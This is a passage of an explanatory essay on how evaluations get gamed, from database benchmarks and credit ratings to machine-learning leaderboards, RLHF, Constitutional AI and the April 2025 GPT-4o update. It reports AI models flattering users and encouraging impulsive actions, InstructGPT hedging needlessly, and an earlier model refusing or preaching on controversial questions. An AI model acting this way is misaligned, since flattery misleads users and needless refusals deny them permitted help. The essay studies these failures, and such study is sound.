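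These rules largely ended the cut-down tests, but they did not stop vendors from designing products for the benchmark. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its score on the first TPC benchmark. According to Kim Shanley's 1998 history of the council, Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which then contained no rule against such features. The council then banned "benchmark specials", features that exist to improve a test result and have little use for ordinary customers. In 1999 it had to retire TPC-D, a test of complex business queries, after vendors learned to calculate many of the answers in advance.

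Makers of workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers, founded a similar consortium in 1988. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, measured processors by running ten real programs and comparing the times with those of an older machine. It combined the ten ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the tenth root. One of the ten, matrix300, spent almost all its time on a single line of code. Compiler writers, whose software translates programs into instructions for the processor, found a way to reorganise that line, and on one IBM machine the program ran about nine times as fast. If the other nine results stay the same, the effect on the overall score is

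9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25.

One line of code could therefore raise the published speed of the whole computer by 25%. SPEC removed matrix300 from its next set of tests. The technique was useful for other programs that multiply large tables of numbers, so the gain was partly real, but few customers would have seen their own work speed up by a quarter.

SPEC also requires companies to disclose their compiler settings, which lets competitors look for suspicious ones. Its members review results submitted to its website, though the vendor normally runs the tests and no independent auditor has to be present. The problem has continued, and in 2024 SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as invalid for comparison because an Intel compiler had used an optimization based on advance knowledge of one test program.

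Both consortia left important choices with vendors. Most of the members who write and retire the tests are companies that sell the products being tested. A vendor chooses which machine to enter, spends as much as it likes on tuning and can withhold a disappointing result. An audit confirms that the published run followed the rules, but a buyer learns nothing from it about unpublished runs.

### When the issuer pays for the grade

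The same freedom to discard bad results has a longer history in finance. A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1909, John Moody began selling investors books that rated American railway bonds. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its main competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

In *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), the economist Lawrence White gives several possible reasons why rating agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating book without paying. Issuers also had a stronger reason to buy ratings, because American regulators had restricted banks to bonds with good ratings since the 1930s. Charging issuers solved the copying problem and let everyone see the ratings for free, but it also made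 the companies being graded the agencies' customers. AI developers now similarly hire some of the evaluators of their own models.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four years between the two agencies' decisions to compare their ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds whose issuers could be expected to pay larger fees or had weaker credit, which is hard to explain by a general change in its standards.

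An issuer can benefit from choosing among agencies even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a 5, and each agency independently gives it a 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. Each agency is right on average, but an issuer that asks two agencies and publishes only the higher rating gets 5.44 on average, and one that asks three and publishes only the highest gets 5.67. Economists call this ratings shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that it gets worse as securities become more complicated, because the agencies' opinions then differ more.

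Before 2008, banks created complicated mortgage securities by pooling thousands of home loans and dividing the payments into slices, the safest of which were meant to earn the top rating, AAA. The bank arranging a deal could often get a preliminary opinion from a rating agency and go to another agency if it didn't like the answer. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

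When issuers shop for ratings, a security with only one rating may be one that another agency judged more harshly. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found evidence of shopping below the AAA level, where slices with a single rating lost more than slices with several. Investors had apparently suspected a problem, since the interest they demanded on single-rated slices helped to predict the losses.

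For AAA ratings, the evidence suggests that issuers may not have needed to hide bad grades, because agencies had already adjusted them to keep the business. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied collateralised debt obligations, which repackage slices of other debts. They found that top-rated slices with grades from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a grade from only one, the opposite of what simple shopping predicts. An agency also tended to raise its rating above its own model's result when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

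The agencies' traditional defence is that they have nothing to sell except their reputation, and that no single fee is worth losing it. Before the crisis there was good evidence for this. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two Federal Reserve economists, looked at about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies protected paying clients, they should have delayed downgrades most for the clients with the most to lose, and those clients' bond prices would have fallen well before their ratings did. The economists found no such pattern and concluded that concern for reputation influenced the agencies more than the incentive to protect clients.

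Their study concerned ordinary corporate bonds, where thousands of companies each pay a small share of an agency's income. Mortgage deals came from a few banks that paid large, repeated fees. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a model in which reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When that business grows too large, the agency in the model gains more by inflating ratings and accepting the eventual loss of trust.

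Competition between rating agencies does not necessarily improve ratings. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings to corporate bonds, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. An agency that expects to lose business to a more generous competitor has less future income to protect by being strict.

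## From government-run tests to public leaderboards in machine learning, 1980s to 2022

Vendors wrote most of the early tests of databases and processors, but in AI research the tests came from the customer, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA had funded much of the field since the early 1960s, and by the 1980s it wanted to know what it was getting for its money.

### Why DARPA wanted a score

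*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on archives and 45 interviews, describes how DARPA for decades gave large grants to a few leading researchers with few conditions. The programme managers who awarded the grants often could not judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of a manager, who had to guess at progress from signs such as a speaker's nervousness.

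Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, said it appealed to funders in the way that schemes for "turning water into gasoline" did, and most of the funding stopped for over a decade. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would immediately show what a grant had produced.

His proposal became the common task method. DARPA chose a task, and every team worked with the same data. The government's measurement laboratory, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept a hidden test set and scored every entry with one metric, which for speech was the share of words a system transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to explain its methods to the others. A manager no longer needed to understand a system to see whether it had improved,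 and researchers could not impress him with a demonstration they had chosen themselves.

In the first contest, in 1987, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model uses probabilities learned from recordings to estimate which words were most likely spoken. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's. BBN won narrowly, and the following year, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won easily.

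The metric was crude because it penalized a transcript no more for dropping "not" than for dropping "the". Even so, it settled an argument that years of debate had not. The result was more useful to a customer who wanted working transcription than to a linguist who wanted to know how people understand speech, because the contest gave no credit for an explanation. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that one colleague compared formal evaluation to "being in first grade again". Researchers went along with it partly because they had few other sources of money.

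### How BLEU scores a translation

Transcription has a right answer, but a sentence can have many good translations. Before 2002, translation researchers who wanted a trustworthy result had to pay people to read the output. That year a team at IBM published BLEU, a metric that compares a system's output with a human translation, called the reference. The formula is

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

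where p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The brevity penalty lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference, since a system could otherwise print only the few words it was sure of.

Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Friday". The table gives scores for two translations of the same length, so the brevity penalty has no effect.

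| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee postponed the vote until Monday | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| The panel delayed the ballot till Friday | 3/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

The first translation gives the wrong day but scores 0.81, while the second is correct but scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. IBM designed BLEU to pool counts across a whole test set, which makes a zero rare, and to allow several references per sentence. In IBM's own trials, BLEU scores calculated this way agreed well with human ratings.

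NIST adopted BLEU for DARPA's translation contests almost immediately. Researchers could now test a change to their system in hours at almost no cost, which sped up progress. In 2003 Franz Och published a method for tuning a translation system directly to raise its BLEU score, so the metric also became a training signal. BLEU favored statistical systems because they assembled their output from phrases found in human translations. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn at the University of Edinburgh showed that BLEU badly underrated a rule-based system that human readers liked. They concluded that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. A group that improved its system's wording in ways BLEU could not detect would have had trouble proving the improvement at a conference.

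### From DARPA's contests to published datasets

Other people could copy the contest format without DARPA's budget. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, created the UCI repository, a collection of datasets that anyone could download. Researchers who used it usually had the test answers and scored their own results, so there was no longer a hidden test or a neutral scorer. In 1993 Bell Labs turned a government collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, one of the best-known datasets in the field. Companies such as Netflix later sponsored contests.

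A record score gradually became close to a requirement for publication at the main conferences, and this changed what researchers reported. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which made methods that learned quickly from little data look good. Tables that listed only final accuracy largely replaced these graphs, according to Koch and Peterson, and researchers lost a reason to develop methods that needed less data.

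University researchers built ImageNet by paying online workers, often less than the minimum wage, to label photographs. Its annual contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used about 1.3 million images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest competitor's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but its builders trained it on graphics cards, which let them expand it to 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Many researchers had given up on neural networks by then. Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says that without a striking result on a test everyone understood, researchers might have taken many more years to change their minds.

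GLUE, published in 2018 by researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, did something similar for language. It averaged scores on nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model built for a single task could not do well on average, so GLUE favoured large general models that developers could adapt to all nine. Google's BERT, released that autumn, raised the best score by more than seven points. Within about a year, the leading systems had passed the benchmark's estimate of human performance. Most of the same researchers, joined by colleagues at Facebook, then replaced GLUE with a harder set of tasks called SuperGLUE.

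No funding agency had told Google to work on those nine tasks. A group of researchers chose GLUE's tasks and scoring and decided when to move on from it, and other laboratories followed because they could show results there. Ken Church, who used to direct language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at just over $6 billion, compared with at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

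To see what happened to other methods, Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 for terms linked to five approaches. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the others stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks were part of the reason, because the safest way to get a record score is to make small changes to the method that already holds it. The timing alone can't prove this, since cheap graphics chips, larger datasets and company investment arrived in the same years, as they acknowledge. Neural networks might have spread on their merits under almost any test of image recognition.

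### Twelve institutions

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured who supplied the datasets. They used Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook's AI researchers that recorded which papers used which datasets. Their sample for this question had 26,535 papers, which used 1,933 datasets a total of 43,140 times. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of the uses.

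They also measured how concentrated dataset use was in 133 research communities, each working on one broad task such as image generation. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60. A community with four datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset had 70% of the uses and the other three had 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of communities, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. When measured across institutions instead of datasets, the coefficient had passed 0.80.

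Many communities also borrowed their tests. In half of the computer-vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved datasets made for another task. Only about 7% of image-generation papers used a dataset designed for image generation. People who had collected photographs to test object recognition therefore helped decide, probably without meaning to, what counted as a good generated picture. Language researchers borrowed much less, and their dataset use became concentrated more slowly.

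Some of this concentration is useful. Results are easier to compare when researchers use the same test, and small laboratories can use data they could not afford to collect. Koch and colleagues measured whose datasets researchers used, but say they did not test whether the twelve institutions shaped the research agenda, so that influence has to be inferred. Their strongest example is face recognition, where four of the eight leading datasets were funded solely by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government. Those funders may value privacy differently from the people in the photographs.

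A later study looked at language models. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, took 248 benchmarks from a public registry and gave each an "authority" score:

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars),

where stars are the bookmarks that programmers give a project on the website GitHub. They split each score equally among the institutions behind the benchmark. Three institutions held about 49% of the total, and the largest held 31%. By comparison, the most productive developer had released only 17% of the models in their sample. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks.

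These figures need more caution than the earlier ones. The study identified institutions by asking a language model where each author had worked, and "unknown" came out as one of the ten best-connected institutions. Some of its numbers also conflict. It reports a concentration index of 0.042, the sum of every institution's squared share, but an institution with a 31% share would alone contribute 0.096, more than twice that total. The headline Gini coefficient is 0.89, yet a table of robustness checks starts from 0.675. The study probably supports the conclusion that a few institutions get most of the attention, but not the exact shares or the claim that concentration has risen since 2021.

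Cebrian and colleagues also simulated evaluators who mostly choose benchmarks that are already popular. Concentration fell sharply once new benchmarks appeared even occasionally, while penalties for overused ones made little difference. Their data offer limited support for introducing new benchmarks as a remedy, since the number of new benchmarks jumped after 2021 but they found no statistically significant change in concentration.

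### Is the benchmark system unjust?

Branford and Kraft argue that this concentration of influence wrongs people. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary institutions can produce oppression without anyone intending it. In their account, many researchers work to raise scores on tests they had no part in choosing, and well-funded companies turn the improvements into products. Researchers who can't afford to compete, or who work on something the tests leave out, struggle to get their work recognised. Users suffer too, because a benchmark written from one culture's point of view is treated as a neutral standard.

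Branford and Kraft's argument about users has the clearest mechanism, and it matches the two-effort model from the first section. If a benchmark's questions are mostly about Western places and people, a developer gains almost nothing on it by paying for data about anywhere else. The weight on that effort is close to zero, so the developer will put almost no effort into it. They cite a review of 20 question-answering benchmarks, co-written by Kraft, in which several had too many questions about men and Western locations. The review supports the first step of the argument, but the paper has no data to show that developers bought less data about other regions because of the benchmarks rather than because their paying customers were mostly Western.

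The case about smaller laboratories is harder to assess, because shared tests have sometimes helped outsiders. BBN's engineers beat a method that linguists considered more respectable, and AlexNet came from a small University of Toronto team working in an unfashionable area. Neither group had to persuade a committee first. Branford and Kraft could reply that both won on terms set by others, and that competing has since become far more expensive. They anticipate the objection that advanced research is inherently expensive, and answer that the high cost looks unavoidable only because current benchmarks define progress so narrowly. The learning curves give this answer some support, since they were an ordinary way of reporting results and gave credit to methods that needed few resources. But small laboratories would still be short of computing power without leaderboards.

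They call the injustice "avoidable", a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown for cases where powerful actors could change an unfair structure but don't. They want tests designed for particular places and uses, and they want the people affected to help decide what counts as good. They don't think public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena achieve this, because voters have no say in the rules and companies can use the votes to improve their products. Local tests would fit local needs better, but scores from different places would be hard to compare, and an unknown laboratory would lose one of its few ways to show outsiders what it can do.

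### Hardt's defence

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he agrees that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce bias and favour large companies, but asks why they worked anyway. In theory, a held-out test set gives a fair estimate of a model's performance only if researchers don't use the results to design their next model. Each time they check a score and adjust the model, they fit it a little more closely to that set. Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and reused them this way for years. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers.

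The scores were unreliable, since a model's accuracy on one dataset often fails to carry over to another, even a similar one. But the rankings held up well. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 generally did better on ImageNet, and the order on ImageNet matched the order on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, and full of errors. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. So a researcher who chose a design because it ranked higher on ImageNet usually chose well, even if its published accuracy was misleading.

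This is good evidence against the fear that years of competition had made the rankings meaningless. *Position* (2026) cites other work that seems to contradict it, which found that the winning model often depends more on the test set than on the method. Both can be true because Hardt's examples compare major designs for a single kind of task, whereas many claimed records are won by margins so small that a different random starting point could erase them.

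The stable rankings do not answer Branford and Kraft's criticism, because ImageNot also ranks models by how accurately they label pictures. It cannot show whether that was the right goal or whose pictures mattered. Hardt argues more broadly that benchmarks must in some sense have worked because AI has made real progress, but this argument has no comparison group. The closest is the period before 1985, when researchers had more freedom and made less progress, but they also had much slower computers.

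Hardt himself doubts that the record will continue. Language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, so nobody outside the developer knows how much each one's training prepared it for a given test. He suggests training every model on the same preparation material before comparing them. A second problem comes from combining many tasks in one ranking. If a leaderboard orders models by their average rank across tasks, the organiser can change the winner just by deciding which other models to list. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They finish last on the two tasks A won but place between B and A on the third, which pushes A from second to fourth there. A's average worsens to 2, and B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores, as GLUE did, prevents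 this reversal, but then a task with widely spread scores can dominate the result.

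## How human preferences and written principles became training signals

Leaderboards rank finished systems, but human judgement can also shape a model during training. Since the late 2010s, developers have paid people to compare a language model's answers and have turned the comparisons into a training signal. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice or summarising an article.

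### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

The developer writes instructions telling raters what makes an answer good. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Training requires scores for far more answers than people could read, so the developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices and uses its scores.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics. A popular basis for the reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

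exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Next, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those the raters saw, so a language model that pursued the score without limit could end up writing strange text that the reward model overrates. To prevent this, the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

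average reward − β × drift,

where drift is the average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the answers the new model gives. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps, which happens when r − β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) is the same for every answer. It follows that an answer's new probability is proportional to

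starting probability × exp(r/β).

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and the starting model is equally likely to flatter the user or criticise the plan. The reward model scores the flattering answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The flattering answer then has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, against 1 for the critical one, so the trained model flatters 88% of the time. A 1-point lead means 73% of raters preferred flattery, so training has exaggerated their preference. With β at 1 the two percentages would match, and with β at 0.2 the model would flatter more than 99% of the time. If the starting model had flattered only 10% of the time, the same training with β at 0.5 would raise that to 45%.

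Rafailov and colleagues propose a simpler method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum, and the developer still writes the instructions and sets β.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of who made each choice.

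The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on each task. The researchers also marked applicants' replies to sensitive requests and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

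*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and exercising authority. OpenAI's hiring test for raters mostly selected people to extend the designers' judgement, since applicants who often disagreed with the researchers were unlikely to get the job.

Once at work, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data usually didn't show when another contractor would have chosen differently.

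The researchers wrote the guidelines and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. During training they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the first people on the customer waiting list were OpenAI employees. The researchers set β at 0.02. If two answers started out equally likely, the formula would give the one with a reward 0.1 higher more than 99% of their combined probability, though real training may stop well short of that optimum.

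The ratings changed the model a great deal. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the model also learned to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward humility was partly responsible, but they had not tested this by training a second model under different instructions.

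The second group of contractors liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of 40 people. But both groups came from the same suppliers. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who had trained it. High marks show that the model has learned to please those raters, whose judgments may not reflect what the researchers care about.

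OpenAI chose to publish excerpts from its guidelines, but outsiders sometimes learn about a company's instructions only through the press. In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had told raters in internal documents to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The documents are evidence of what xAI wanted from its raters, but measuring how far the instructions changed Grok's answers would require comparing versions trained with and without them.

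### Written principles in place of ratings

When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked its raters to favor harmless answers, they rewarded evasive ones, so its model often refused controversial questions. Changing the instructions would have required a new round of ratings, and RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the ratings on harm with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

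The researchers began with 182,831 prompts, most written by a language model, that were intended to provoke harmful answers. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

The new model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A second AI model chose between them according to another randomly chosen principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. These choices replaced human comparisons on harm, but people still supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness. The researchers trained one reward model on both sets of comparisons and then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

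Human judges found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm, about as helpful, and almost never evasive. Part of this advantage may come from a new instruction telling judges to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The raters whose judgments trained the older model had not been told this, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change probably lowered that model's score.

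With too much training, the new model became preachy. It replied to a question about white superiority by condemning racism and then assuring the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, a change that would otherwise have required new ratings. The answers seemed to improve, but the researchers judged this by reading examples and did not measure it.

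A list of principles is easier to debate than a mass of ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this case by contrasting a readable constitution with crowdworkers' opaque choices. But whoever writes the list gains influence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that designers choose principles specific enough to carry some of their own preferences, whereas instructions to raters are often very general. Bai and colleagues described their 16 principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a wider group should develop future ones.

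The principles also leave much of the interpretation to the AI judge. Two people can accept the rule "choose the less harmful answer" and still disagree about hard cases, so what the reward model learns depends on how the judge reads the rule. An outsider can read the 16 principles in a few minutes but would struggle to check the 182,831 judgements. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a trained model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

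### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer normally combines several reward signals, including human preferences, automatic checks and safety tests, and has to decide how much each counts. In April 2025 OpenAI got the balance wrong and released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

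The update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The formula for the optimum shows how a moderate change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings favour the flattering one by 2 points. If only the primary signal counts and β is 0.5, a model initially equally likely to give either answer will flatter 12% of the time. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60% and the thumbs ratings get the other 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points higher, and the model flatters 60% of the time. These numbers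 are illustrative, because OpenAI's account gives no weights. It also reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it, as would be expected if the problem was that it pleased them too much. None of the release tests checked for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI favored the test results over their impressions and released the update.

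The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a roughly day-long return to the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the user trials looked good. In its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

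Millions of users had in effect become raters, without any say in how their clicks would count. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a comforting reply is not asking for a model that flatters everyone.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave, and by April 2025 it already included a rule against sycophancy. The rule did little to prevent sycophancy that month, because the combined reward signals encouraged it and no release test checked for it.

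Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from departments such as research, product, legal and communications approve the final version. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users can change defaults such as tone, and companies that build products on the model can change more, but neither can override the top level, which OpenAI calls "root".

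OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people to read and deliberately left out the details of training. The document is usually up to three months ahead of the models' behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons why a model may depart from it, including training that accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour. In March 2026 the company released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible, along with results for its models over time. Newer models did better, though a small part of the difference arose because OpenAI judged older models by newer rules. Outsiders can examine the scenarios and results, but OpenAI wrote both the scenarios and the rules they test.

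Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It names the lead authors, other senior staff and "several Claude models" as contributors, and thanks external reviewers. It describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should be consistent. The Decoder reported that earlier versions were basically lists of principles. The new one explains the reasons behind its values and keeps rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions.

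Anthropic links its document more directly to training than OpenAI does. It explains in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude uses the constitution to create training data for later models, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Claude therefore does some of the work that human raters did for InstructGPT, and its reading of the constitution influences later models. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to report departures in places such as system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

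Each company decides what its own document says and when to change it. Anthropic has waived copyright in its constitution, so anyone may copy or rewrite it, but a rewritten copy has no effect on Claude unless Anthropic adopts it. Neither document is enough to predict a model's behaviour, because that also depends on how the developer weights its reward signals.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting members of the public write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults who reflected the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools, and they excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

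Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

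To avoid simple majority rule, the researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose two-thirds of participants are in the larger group. A statement supported by 99% of the larger group and 66% of the smaller one has 88% support overall, but scores only 0.99 × 0.66 = 0.65. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify, even though the first has more support overall.

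*Alignment as Jurisprudence* still regards the process as a kind of majority rule, and the formula partly supports this view. A statement supported by 99% of the larger group and 74% of the smaller one would pass, even though a quarter of the smaller group did not agree. A minority too small to form its own group gets no special protection. The researchers also based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution, taking the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public because the company's text contained 95 distinct ideas.

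Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ. Accuracy on BBQ partly reflects reasoning ability, but better reasoning is unlikely to explain the difference, given the equal results on the other tests. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

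The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic decided what to take from it. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company reported adding a principle about respecting disability rights from the project.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank alternative answers to contested questions, then compared their rankings with its existing rules, the Model Spec. Staff decided which disagreements should lead to changes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this process led to several improvements to the Spec in September 2025. The notes on the August 2026 revision, which covers teenagers' relationships with the assistant and questions with false premises, mention no public consultation.

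A larger or more representative sample would make these exercises fairer, but people would still disagree. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. The developer would still have to decide which groups to recognise and which rules none of them could change.

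## Chatbot Arena: a public vote that became a company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. It ranks models from many developers using votes from anyone who visits, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs-up buttons collect opinions for one developer. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. It is now a company, and its customers include some of the developers it ranks.

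### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can ask follow-up questions before choosing the better answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents people from judging a model by its reputation.

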